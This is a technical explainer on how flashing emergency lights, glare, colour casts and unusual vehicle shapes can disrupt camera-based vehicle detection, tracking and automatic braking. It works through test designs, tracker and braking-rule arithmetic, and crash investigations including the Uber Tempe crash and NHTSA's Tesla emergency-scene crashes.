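Even perfect estimates would not show whether a detector can find the vehicles in an image. Aher calculates the health value from the strength of the added effect and a fixed weight for its type, without running an object detector. A clip can therefore have a low value even if every car in it is easy to detect.

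### Evidence on brightness and flare

Researchers usually study such weaknesses by artificially damaging ordinary photographs and counting how many more errors a detector makes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes a widely used set of 15 effects, including fog, motion blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The final result is the average over all effects, which doesn't reliably predict performance under emergency lights because a detector can handle fog and compression well and still fail under glare.

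*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four newer detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, also fell steadily as the damage to COCO photographs increased, with similar curves for all four. The test mixed different kinds of damage, so it can't show how much brightness alone contributed, but the results make it less likely that the PaniCar effect is limited to detectors from 2015.

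The evidence for flare is more direct but more limited. *FlareX* (2025), which presents an image dataset for training flare-removal software, includes photographs in which a detector misses bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but finds them once software has removed the flare. In another example, flare makes the detector label bicycles as motorcycles. These pictures show that flare can hide a road user from a detector, but they are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

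Feldman and colleagues had less success with flare removal. The four existing methods they tried on videos of emergency vehicles hardly raised the detectors' average scores, and some lowered them. Either flare is not the main problem in those videos, or the software removed it badly or distorted the vehicle's image. Comparing the same vehicle with and without real flare, as in the post test described earlier, avoids this ambiguity because no software has to repair the picture.

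*Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey of research on wide-angle car cameras, notes that sun flare can hide cars and pedestrians but finds it unclear whether every optical fault harms every driving task. Because a visible defect in a frame may not affect detection, it is only a reason to check the detector's score.

### Evidence on colour

White balance errors are the best-measured type of colour error. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated a camera that has misjudged the colour of the light. They made ten versions of nearly every picture in the ImageNet validation set, a standard test for programs that name the main object in a photograph. The versions combined five colour temperatures, from orange to bluish, with two styles of camera processing. Six well-known networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate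 on these versions than on the original pictures.

Afifi and Brown blame the training images. People tend to discard photographs with a strong colour cast, so collections taken from the web contain mostly photographs with balanced colour. COCO's photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the four PaniCar detectors were probably also trained on few images with a strong colour cast.

The loss was much smaller in a task closer to vehicle detection. When two networks labelled every pixel of a scene as road, car, wall and so on, the overlap between their labels and the correct ones fell by only 2 to 3 points. Choosing among 1,000 classes, many of which differ mainly in colour or texture, is probably more sensitive to a tint than finding a car. But the simulated errors resemble ordinary warm and cool light, and a pure blue lamp shifts colours much further.

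Brightness can also cause colour errors. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) tested six networks that estimate the colour of the light in a scene, which is the first step in white balance. The networks made markedly larger errors when only the brightness differed from their training images. If a camera uses such a network, a white flash could leave a tint in the corrected picture. Simpler white-balance methods may behave differently, and makers of driving cameras rarely publish which method they use.

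An experiment with robots suggests that testing a detector on grey images can show whether it depends on colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested networks that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. When the researchers fed grey images to a network with ordinary training, its success rate fell to almost zero. A version trained with artificially varied images did about as well in grey as in colour, because it had learned to rely on shape and position rather than colour.

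A tester can convert the frames of an emergency-light film to grey and run the detector again. If the score still drops with each flash, the tint is not necessary for the effect. If the drops disappear and the detector still scores the car highly in grey frames with the lamps off, colour matters. The robot result also suggests that a detector that has learned to ignore colour may perform better when blue light falls on a car door, but must rely on shape alone when the vehicle itself looks unusual.

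### What still images leave out

Most of the image tests above use separate still pictures, so they can show how much a given amount of flare lowers accuracy, but not what happens when flare comes and goes. If a detector misses vehicles in 20 per cent of damaged pictures, it may miss the same fifth of vehicles in every frame, or it may miss every vehicle in a fifth of frames. On the road, a car might therefore never detect a particular fire engine, or might only lose it briefly at each flash.

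Still pictures also leave out the camera's own adjustments of exposure and colour after each flash.

DRIVE-C uses video, but each clip has one kind of damage at one fixed strength, so nothing in it flashes either. A tester could simulate flashing by switching between a glare clip and its clean original, because the two match frame by frame. At 30 frames a second, a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second has a cycle of about 23 frames. Repeating a pattern of nine glare frames and 14 clean ones would imitate a lamp that is lit about 40 per cent of the time. A 128-frame clip holds about five and a half of these cycles.

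The tester would have to draw boxes around the vehicles, because DRIVE-C has none. The artificial glare also doesn't come from a lamp on a vehicle's roof, so the result would be useful mainly for comparing detectors before filming real lamps.

### Rare vehicles in unusual positions

Crash scenes are unusual even with the emergency lights off. A forward camera mostly films other vehicles from behind or, in oncoming traffic, from the front, but a fire engine parked across a lane shows its full side. An ambulance with its rear doors open shows a lit interior instead of the flat panel and two tail lights a detector would have learned to recognize. Cones and people hide wheels and the lower edge of the bodywork. Road crews may add an arrow board, a panel of amber lamps that directs traffic into another lane. The board changes both the light and the outline of the vehicle carrying it.

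The labels in the main datasets don't show how often such vehicles appear in a detector's training data. COCO and BDD100K have classes for cars, buses and trucks, but none for fire engines, ambulances or police cars. Waymo's open driving dataset puts them all under "vehicle". The nuScenes dataset has classes for ambulances and police cars but not for fire engines. None of these class lists distinguishes a vehicle parked across a lane from one driving along it.

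A developer can estimate the number by sampling. If someone checks 3,000 randomly chosen trucks and finds no fire engine, the true share is probably below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. They can also note each vehicle's angle and whether people or cones hide part of it.

Accuracy on rare vehicles is equally hard to judge from published results. An overall figure for "truck" depends mostly on the common types in the dataset, such as delivery vans and lorries. Small test sets also add a lot of uncertainty. The night images used by Mahin and colleagues contained 22 trucks. If a detector found 15 of them, or 68 per cent, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 84 per cent.

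Ben Nassi's argument, based on the different shapes of emergency vehicles, doesn't settle whether the type of vehicle matters. The differences make a single common shape an unlikely cause, but each type could still be hard to detect for its own reason. A police car may be an ordinary saloon seen at an unusual angle, while a fire engine has an unusual shape however it is viewed.

### When markings for people don't help the car

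A test from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows that braking systems can fail because of how an object looks, even without flashing lamps. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. One outfit had reflective strips at the joints, a pattern that helps drivers recognise a moving person.

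IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in each car's speed before it reached the dummy. A reduction of 100 per cent would mean a complete stop. These are the low-beam results for two of the cars.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
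| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every trial but one, so the failure isn't inherent in automatic braking. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed did so despite having radar.

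Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips on black cloth may have looked like separate pieces instead of one human form. That is plausible, and a fire engine poses the same kind of problem when its stripes shine brightly but its dark bodywork disappears. But the cars were complete products and the researchers had no access to their detectors' scores, so the fault could lie in the camera, the detector, or the way the system combined data from its sensors. The researchers also ran only a few trials in each condition and did no statistical tests.

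Emergency workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, which the IIHS study did not include. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using four cars with five runs in each condition. The table shows how many runs ended without the car hitting the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
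|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, high-visibility clothing had opposite effects for the Accord and the Malibu. The four cars together avoided a collision in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 with high-visibility ones, so a tester who averaged across the cars would conclude that the clothing doesn't matter.

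Five runs are too few to be sure about either car, though. If clothing had no effect and the Accord avoided a collision in two of its ten night runs, both of those runs would be among the five in ordinary clothes 22 per cent of the time. Its braking record is somewhat stronger evidence, because the Accord braked in three of the five runs in ordinary clothes and in none of the high-visibility ones, which would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

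The Tesla's daytime result shows why testers should record more than collisions. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes in daylight, the car's automatic braking never came on. The car avoided the dummy in three runs only because the driver released the accelerator after the warning and the electric motor slowed the car. Counting those runs as successful automatic braking would have hidden the problem.

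### Two causes in one test

AAA's test is factorial, meaning it covers every combination of the conditions under study, so it can separate the effect of emergency lights from that of vehicle shape. It needs an ordinary car and a fire engine, each with lights off and on, in daylight and in the dark, which makes eight combinations.

The average confidence scores in this table are invented.

| Vehicle | Ambient light | Lights off | Lights on | Change |
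|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Daylight | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary car | Dark | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.24 |
| Fire engine | Daylight | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Fire engine | Dark | 0.76 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

The main effect of a condition is the average change it causes across all combinations of the other conditions. Switching on the lights changes the score by −0.01, −0.24, −0.03 and −0.44, so their main effect is −0.18. Replacing the car with the fire engine lowers the average score from 0.89 to 0.68, a main effect of about −0.21.

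These averages can mislead because the lights have a much larger effect at night than by day. They lower the score by an average of 0.34 in the dark and 0.02 in daylight. The difference between these effects, −0.32, is the interaction between lights and darkness, which measures how far the effect of one depends on the other. Someone who tested only by day would wrongly conclude that the lights are harmless.

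In these trials, whether the reflective jacket helped the Mazda depended on the street lighting. The jacket increased the car's average speed reduction from 30 to 53 per cent without street lighting and from 31 to 58 per cent at 10 lux, but lowered it from 84 to 62 per cent at 20 lux.

### Does the light harm the fire engine more?

In the invented table, the lights cost the fire engine 0.44 in the dark and the car only 0.24. It looks as though something about the fire engine makes the light more harmful. But the conversion from evidence to score exaggerates losses in the middle of the scale, so the tester should also compare the totals behind the scores:

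z = ln(score / (1 − score))

For the car, z falls from 2.75 to 0.85, and for the fire engine, it falls from 1.15 to −0.75. The light lowers z by 1.9 for both vehicles, but the fire engine starts with less evidence.

At a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would usually report the unlit fire engine (0.76) and the car with flashing lights (0.70), but not the fire engine with flashing lights (0.32). The miss therefore results from the vehicle's shape and the light together. Because the two losses are equal, addressing either one would help. Training on more fire engines would raise the detector's confidence when the lights are off, and reducing the effect of the light would preserve more of that confidence when they flash.

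If the fire engine's z had fallen by 4 and the car's by 1.9, there would be a real interaction between light and shape. Reflective stripes that saturate the image, or a large white side that catches the lamp's light, could cause this. The tester would then have to film fire engines with their lights on, because results from ordinary cars would underestimate the drop.

The tester should convert each frame's score to z before averaging, since averaging the scores first gives a different result. Frames with no detection have a score of zero, for which z is minus infinity. Setting a fixed minimum score, such as 0.001, keeps z finite, and the tester should check that a different minimum doesn't change the conclusion.

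### Running the test

The same portable lamps should go on both vehicles. If the car carries two lamps and the fire engine uses its own dozen, the tester can't separate the effect of vehicle shape from the effect of the extra light. A second series with the fire engine's built-in lamps shows how much more the real equipment disrupts detection. A fire engine's roof is also higher than a car's, so the lamps will appear in different parts of the image. The tester can't avoid this entirely but can repeat one recording with the lamps on a stand at car height.

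Both vehicles should stand at the same distance and angle from the camera. The fire engine fills more of the frame, which normally makes detection easier. Moving it further away to match the other vehicle's size in the picture would weaken the lamps' light at the lens. Equal distance is the better choice for questions about braking. The tester should also accept "car", "truck" and "bus" as correct for both vehicles, because otherwise the fire engine would score badly when the detector correctly labels it a truck.

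An interaction takes more recordings to measure than a simple difference. Suppose the average score for one combination typically varies by 0.05 each time the tester sets up the scene. With five set-ups per combination, the difference between lights off and on has a standard error of about 0.03. The interaction compares two such differences, so its standard error is about 0.045. An interaction of 0.20 would be clear, but one of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. Five set-ups of all eight combinations take 40 recordings.

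Every further condition with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so adding angle, open doors and people beside the vehicle to the basic eight would make 64. A smaller plan is to run the eight basic combinations first, then add cones, people, open doors or an arrow board to the worst one, one at a time, each with the lights off and on. This won't reveal every interaction, but it will show which additions are worth testing fully.

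### Where PaniCar fits

PaniCar already covers half of this design. Its ambient-light test includes an ordinary car in both light and darkness, with the flashing lights on and off. The scores became less stable only when darkness and flashing lights were combined, which is an interaction, although Feldman and colleagues don't use the term. Putting the lamps on a familiar kind of car made sense here, because an unusual shape can't explain the change.

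Because the team used a Fiesta, it has no comparable results for a fire engine. The angle test turned the Fiesta but did not replace it with another type of vehicle. The team's 243 YouTube videos show real emergency vehicles, but they can't separate the effect of light from that of shape because there are no lights-off videos for comparison and no separate scores for each vehicle type.

A tester could make the missing recordings at a fire station in one evening. The crew would park an engine in the yard before sunset, and the tester would film it once with its emergency lights off and once with them on, then repeat both recordings after dark from the same spot. If the detector gave the engine a low score with its lights off, it would need better training on fire engines, regardless of how the lights affected the score.

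## From missed frames to a missed vehicle

When the detector misses a vehicle in some frames, the effect on braking depends on the tracker, the car's other sensors and the rules that prevent needless emergency stops.

### How a tracker bridges a gap

A tracker predicts where each known vehicle will appear in each new frame, usually by assuming the vehicle keeps moving as before. It then matches the detector's boxes to these predictions and corrects each track with its matching box. A track without a match can continue for a while on prediction alone, which engineers call coasting.

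Two settings largely determine what happens when the detector loses a vehicle. The maximum age is how long the tracker keeps a track without new detections before deleting it. The confirmation count is how many detections a new track needs before the rest of the software can use it.

Suppose a camera records 36 frames a second and the detector misses a parked police car in six frames in a row. With a maximum age of ten frames, the tracker keeps the track through the gap, along with its identity and speed estimate. With a maximum age of four, the tracker deletes the track during the gap and treats the police car as a new object when the detector finds it again. If the confirmation count is three, the software has to wait three more frames to use the new track, and perhaps longer for a reliable speed estimate.

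A high maximum age has its own cost, because the software could brake for a vehicle that has already turned off the road.

### The PaniCar tracker test

Feldman and colleagues ran three public trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on Faster R-CNN's detections from a 60-second AZDOME video. The confidence score rose and fell with the lights whether or not they used a tracker. They concluded that trackers do not compensate for the detector's losses.

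The plots don't support that conclusion because they show confidence scores, not whether the tracker kept its track on the car. A tracker normally passes on the detector's score unchanged, so the score could fall to 0.3 at every flash while the track remained unbroken.

The film was probably also a weak test. Its length and camera match those of the blue-lamp film from the frequency analysis, in which Faster R-CNN missed the vehicle in only a few frames. If they are the same film, the trackers had hardly any gaps to bridge. The team already had recordings from the same camera of red-and-blue lamps, which caused far more detection loss.

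The paper doesn't give the trackers' settings either. Public tracking programs often keep a track for about 30 frames without a matching detection, which is 1.25 seconds on the AZDOME. With that setting, a track could survive even if the detector missed the car for a whole 0.77-second flash cycle. ByteTrack also tries to match low-scoring boxes that other trackers discard, so a low score doesn't necessarily leave a gap in the track.

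A better test would record, for every frame, whether the car has a track, the track's identity number, and how well its predicted box overlaps the true one. The tester could then count the breaks in tracking and measure the longest. The tester should also log the estimated distance and closing speed, since the braking decision depends on them. Some programs hide coasting tracks from their output by default, which makes a surviving track look lost, so the tester has to turn that setting off.

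The camera should be moving too, because a tracker can easily predict the position of a parked car filmed by a parked camera. When the camera is in a car approaching at speed, the vehicle grows and shifts in the picture, which makes its position harder to predict.

### Why radar may not fill the gap

Radar could back up the camera because flashing lights do not affect it, but its speed measurements do not distinguish a parked fire engine from stationary scenery. Radar measures distance and, from the change in frequency of the returning wave, closing speed. A car travelling at 110 km/h closes on a van doing 80 km/h at 30 km/h, which makes the van stand out from the scenery. The car closes on a parked fire engine at 110 km/h, the same speed at which it closes on every sign, guardrail and bridge straight ahead.

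A radar could distinguish the fire engine from the bridge by height, but many automotive radars measure height poorly or not at all. A bridge five metres above the radar and 100 metres away is less than three degrees above the horizontal. If the beam is several degrees tall, the bridge and a fire engine beneath it can return similar echoes. Many systems therefore discount stationary echoes unless the camera also detects a vehicle there.

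This makes the two sensors less independent than they look. If the software brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the car won't brake for a fire engine that the camera has lost, even if the radar detects it. If either sensor can trigger the brakes alone, the car can brake for vehicles the camera misses, but it may also brake unnecessarily for overhead bridges. Newer radars that measure height reduce this problem.

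Speed has also limited production braking systems. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the 2017 Volvo XC90's own braking system could prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle only up to a speed difference of 31 mph (50 km/h). Above that, it could only reduce the impact. A high-speed crash therefore doesn't prove that such a car failed to detect the obstacle.

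Feldman and colleagues could not explain why the radar did not prevent the Tesla crashes. They also note a move towards cars that rely on cameras and have no radar as a backup.

### Rules against false braking

Braking software usually waits until a hazard has lasted for some minimum time, to avoid braking for false detections. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and inserted obstacles that did not exist. On the highway, these false obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs, and most of those that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent.

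*CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of road-user safety, also counts a pedestrian or cyclist as perceived only after three consecutive frames. Three frames last 83 milliseconds at 36 frames a second but 300 milliseconds at ten, so a persistence rule is hard to interpret without the frame rate.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a braking rule in unusual detail. The system is a lidar backup for an automated car, scanning ten times a second and tested in simulation at up to 30 km/h. It brakes if an object with a settled track remains an urgent collision risk for three consecutive scans. It keeps a separate count for each track identity and resets that count to zero if the condition fails for a single scan.

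The same system has a second way to trigger braking, which works better for an object that vanishes and returns with a new identity because it doesn't require a speed estimate. When a track is too new for a reliable speed, the software can brake based on position alone if the object has been inside the car's stopping distance for two consecutive scans. It can brake on the first scan if the object is very close and blocks enough of the path.

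### A flashing lamp at 110 km/h

A car at 110 km/h travels 30.6 metres a second. If an emergency lamp flashes 1.3 times a second, the car covers about 24 metres in each 0.77-second cycle. If the detector loses the vehicle for a fifth of each cycle, each gap lasts about 0.15 seconds, during which the car covers about 5 metres. Braking to a stop from 110 km/h at 7 metres per second squared takes about 67 metres.

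With eight seconds of visibility, the car covers 244 metres and passes through about ten cycles, roughly seven of them before the last point at which it could still stop. No single gap lasts the whole approach, so the danger comes from software that restarts its decision after every gap.

The inputs to this example come from different sources. The flash rate is that of PaniCar's blue lamp, while the one-fifth loss is the share of Faster R-CNN's scores that fell below 0.4 with the red-and-blue set. The braking rate was a limit in Uber's test software, and the eight seconds come from NHTSA's crash investigation. The example also assumes that the missed frames in each cycle are consecutive, which the detection-loss figures don't show.

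For a flash rate f and a lost share s, each cycle contains:

gap = s / f

unbroken detection = (1 − s) / f

Here the detector loses the vehicle for 0.15 seconds and then detects it for 0.62 seconds. A track survives the gap if its maximum age is longer than 0.15 seconds. A rule that requires unbroken detections can succeed only if the required time, plus any time needed to confirm a new track, fits within the 0.62 seconds.

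The next table compares several settings. The delay is the most time the gaps can add to the decision. The impact speed is √(2 × 7 × extra distance), assuming the car would otherwise have started braking at the last possible moment.

| Maximum age of track | Persistence rule | Added delay | Extra distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 s, coasting counts | None | 0 m | 0 km/h |
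| 0.5 s | 0.3 s of detections, count pauses in gaps | 0.15 s | 5 m | 29 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 0.3 s of unbroken detections | 0.45 s | 14 m | 50 km/h |
| 0.1 s | Three frames to confirm, then 0.3 s unbroken | 0.54 s | 16 m | 55 km/h |
| Any | 0.7 s of unbroken detections | Rule never met | – | 110 km/h |

In the first row, the flashing makes no difference. In the third, the worst case occurs when the gap begins just before the count reaches 0.3 seconds. The software loses that time and can't start counting again until the gap ends. In the last row, the count returns to zero about ten times during the approach and never finishes, although the detector reports the vehicle in 80 per cent of frames.

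Keeping a track through missed detections is not enough if the braking rule ignores coasting frames, in which the tracker only predicts the vehicle's position. A slow decision does not always cause a collision, because the outcome also depends on how far away the vehicle is when the system starts counting frames towards braking. A system that starts at 120 metres can lose 14 metres and still stop in time, but one that starts at 67 metres has no distance to spare.

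Faster flashing shortens both the gaps in detection and the unbroken stretches between them. At four flashes a second, the UN limit, the same one-fifth loss gives gaps of 0.05 seconds, which almost any tracker could bridge. But each unbroken stretch lasts 0.2 seconds, so a rule that requires 0.3 seconds of unbroken detections would never be met. Testing with only a slow lamp would miss this failure.

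### Scattered misses and grouped misses

Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of frames at random, and the software needs 11 detections in a row, or about 0.3 seconds at 36 frames a second. The average wait is:

(1 − 0.8¹¹) / (0.2 × 0.8¹¹) ≈ 53 frames

That is about 1.5 seconds instead of 0.3, and the car travels 36 metres in the extra time. Scattered misses are worse for this rule than the flashing lamp, which causes the same detection loss in one gap per cycle and adds at most 0.45 seconds.

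A flashing lamp can make a tracker lose a vehicle more often than random misses would. If each frame has an independent 20% chance of being missed, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625, so a tracker with a maximum age of five frames would rarely lose a vehicle to random misses. A lamp can cause six consecutive misses in every flash cycle.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes a way to study vehicle control by replacing the camera and detector with a statistical model of their errors, including missed detections. To simulate the effect of emergency lights, the model must include the timing of the misses as well as their average rate. The simplest way to reproduce that timing is to replay a recorded confidence trace.

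### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no sensor fault, and flashing lights played no part. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but its software kept reclassifying her.

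Each change discarded the history of where she had been. Without that history, the software could not tell that she was crossing the road. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and next lane |
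| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

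The one-second delay was a serious flaw, but most of the useful time had passed before it began. The car was more than 100 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. By then it needed 27 metres to stop, even if it immediately braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Reaching that limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, because the software also restricted how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed.

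After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

The case is only a partial parallel to PaniCar, because the changing classifications came mostly from lidar and the software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. Still, the case shows that software can detect an object almost continuously but still respond too late because it keeps discarding earlier information about that object.

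If a detector switches between "car" and "truck" as the lights flash, a tracker that starts a new history for each class could show the same fault. Feldman and colleagues did not report class changes, so it is unknown whether emergency lights cause them. A tester can check by logging the class and track identity together.

### What complete systems do with detector errors

Detection loss alone is a poor predictor of crashes. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) took earlier attacks that made detectors miss objects and tested them in a closed loop, where the car's movements change what its sensors receive next. None of the representative attacks caused a collision or a traffic violation. Attacks redesigned to account for the rest of the driving system were much more effective.

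Ganiuly and colleagues made the vehicle ahead disappear from a simulated car's lidar detections during highway driving. Detection losses of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the braking software treated it as new and restarted its hazard estimate.

At 1.3 flashes a second, a gap of 0.4 seconds would take up 52 per cent of each cycle, compared with one-fifth in the worked example. When detections alternated between consecutive frames, the short gaps instead made the simulated car brake and release repeatedly in 52.4 per cent of runs.

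The exact percentages are less reliable than the mechanism. Under normal conditions, the controller was supposed to brake when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The paper reports emergency braking in 6.1 per cent of those runs, but it also reports that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. Both figures can be correct only if the controller's estimates were quite inaccurate. The controllers were also deliberately simple, and a commercial car may handle a returning vehicle better.

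A tester needs to weigh each gap in detection by when it happens. According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), standard accuracy measures penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. For an emergency vehicle in the car's own lane, the tester should mark the last point at which the car can still stop and separately report the gaps just before it.

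*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, recommends recording whether later stages damp, preserve or amplify an error. For emergency lights, that means using one clock to log the length of each gap in the detections, the track and the braking decision. For example, a tracker that keeps the track unbroken through a 0.15-second gap in the detections has damped the error, while a persistence rule that turns the same gap into a 0.45-second braking delay has amplified it.

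## Judging whether the lights caused a crash

When a car on Autopilot hits a police car with flashing lights, the lights are an obvious possible cause, but the police car was also stationary, the road was probably dark, and the driver probably wasn't watching. To attribute the crash to the lights, an investigator has to show that they were flashing in the camera's view, that the detector lost the vehicle because of them, and that the car would have braked in time with the lights off. No investigation of the Tesla crashes has published evidence for all three.

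For a Level 2 system to crash, the car has to miss the hazard and the driver has to fail to step in. A phone in the driver's hand explains why the driver didn't brake, but the car's failure to brake still needs a separate explanation.

### What an investigator needs

| Evidence | What to obtain |
|---|---|
| Video | Every frame of the approach at full resolution, with exposure time and gain |
| Detector log | Box, class and confidence score in each frame, including scores below the threshold |
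| Tracker log | Track identity, estimated distance and closing speed |
| Radar data | Whether an echo came back from the vehicle and whether the software discarded it |
| Lighting | Which lamps were on, their flash pattern, street lighting and the car's headlights |
| Driver | Gaze, hands, pedals and any alerts |
| Settings | Software version, whether automatic braking was on, and the speed range of each function |

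Investigators rarely get this much evidence. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, running Ford's BlueCruise system, drove into stationary cars at night. In the Philadelphia crash, the car saved its detection data five times a second for the last two seconds before impact. It also saved one 160-by-120-pixel camera image a second.

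Those data could not have shown a PaniCar effect even if emergency lights had been present. A lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second completes fewer than three cycles in two seconds. Five readings a second can track only up to 2.5 flashes a second, so a lamp flashing four times a second would appear in the log to flash once a second.

In the other crash, in San Antonio, the same module saved no data. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police video showed the Ford's hazard lights working after the crash. The investigators never found out why the data was missing.

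US rules set what a car's event data recorder must store, such as speed and braking, but they don't cover driver assistance systems. Most of the useful data came from modules that Ford had fitted voluntarily, and investigators needed Ford's help to read them. The NTSB said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could even have established that BlueCruise was on.

Witnesses can be wrong about lights. A driver who swerved around the stopped Honda in San Antonio recalled no lights on it, but police video showed its tail lights on and one hazard lamp flashing after the crash, and a laboratory found a stretched filament in another rear bulb. A filament stretches when an impact jolts it while it is hot, so the bulb was lit when the Ford hit. LEDs have no filament, so this method won't work on most modern light bars. For those, investigators have to rely on video from the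 scene, the emergency vehicle's own camera or a record of its light controls.

A car's rating of its driver's attention can also be misleading. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for no more than about a second in total, yet the car's monitoring system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. An investigator should ask for the gaze data behind such a rating.

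If the logs are missing, the best substitute is to restage the approach. The test needs the same model of car running the software version the crashed car had, a matching emergency vehicle in the same position, and the same ambient light. The tester makes several runs with the emergency lights off and several with them on. If the car brakes only when they are off, the lights are a credible cause. If it fails to brake either way, something else was enough to cause the failure.

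### The sixteen Tesla crashes

NHTSA's list of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes grew from eleven to sixteen. The agency added six crashes, some involving trucks that carry a crash cushion to protect road workers. It dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on.

Dropping the Laguna Beach crash made sense for a study of emergency scenes, but it shows why the set of crashes can't be used to test the effect of lights. NHTSA chose the crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, so the set has no comparison group of stopped vehicles without emergency lights.

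All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where cars approach stopped vehicles at high speed. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. According to NHTSA, forward collision warnings activated immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact.

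The warnings mean that in most cases some part of the system had registered an obstacle, but much too late. The delay could have occurred because flashing lights repeatedly interrupted detection, because the software discounted a stationary object, or because the detector failed to recognise a fire engine parked at an angle. NHTSA's summary doesn't include when each car first detected the emergency vehicle or what the camera contributed, so we can't tell from the timing of the warnings which explanation is right.

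When Autopilot exits less than a second before impact, the driver can do almost nothing with the returned control, but the exit didn't cause the danger, which had been in view for several seconds. The late exit matters mainly for counting crashes, because a tally of those with Autopilot on at the moment of impact would leave some out. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting avoids this by covering any qualifying crash in which a Level 2 system was in use during the previous 30 seconds.

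Eleven of the sixteen crashes had detailed data. None of the drivers in those eleven took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all the cars had detected hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. Most drivers had apparently done what the car required, which was to keep their hands on the wheel.

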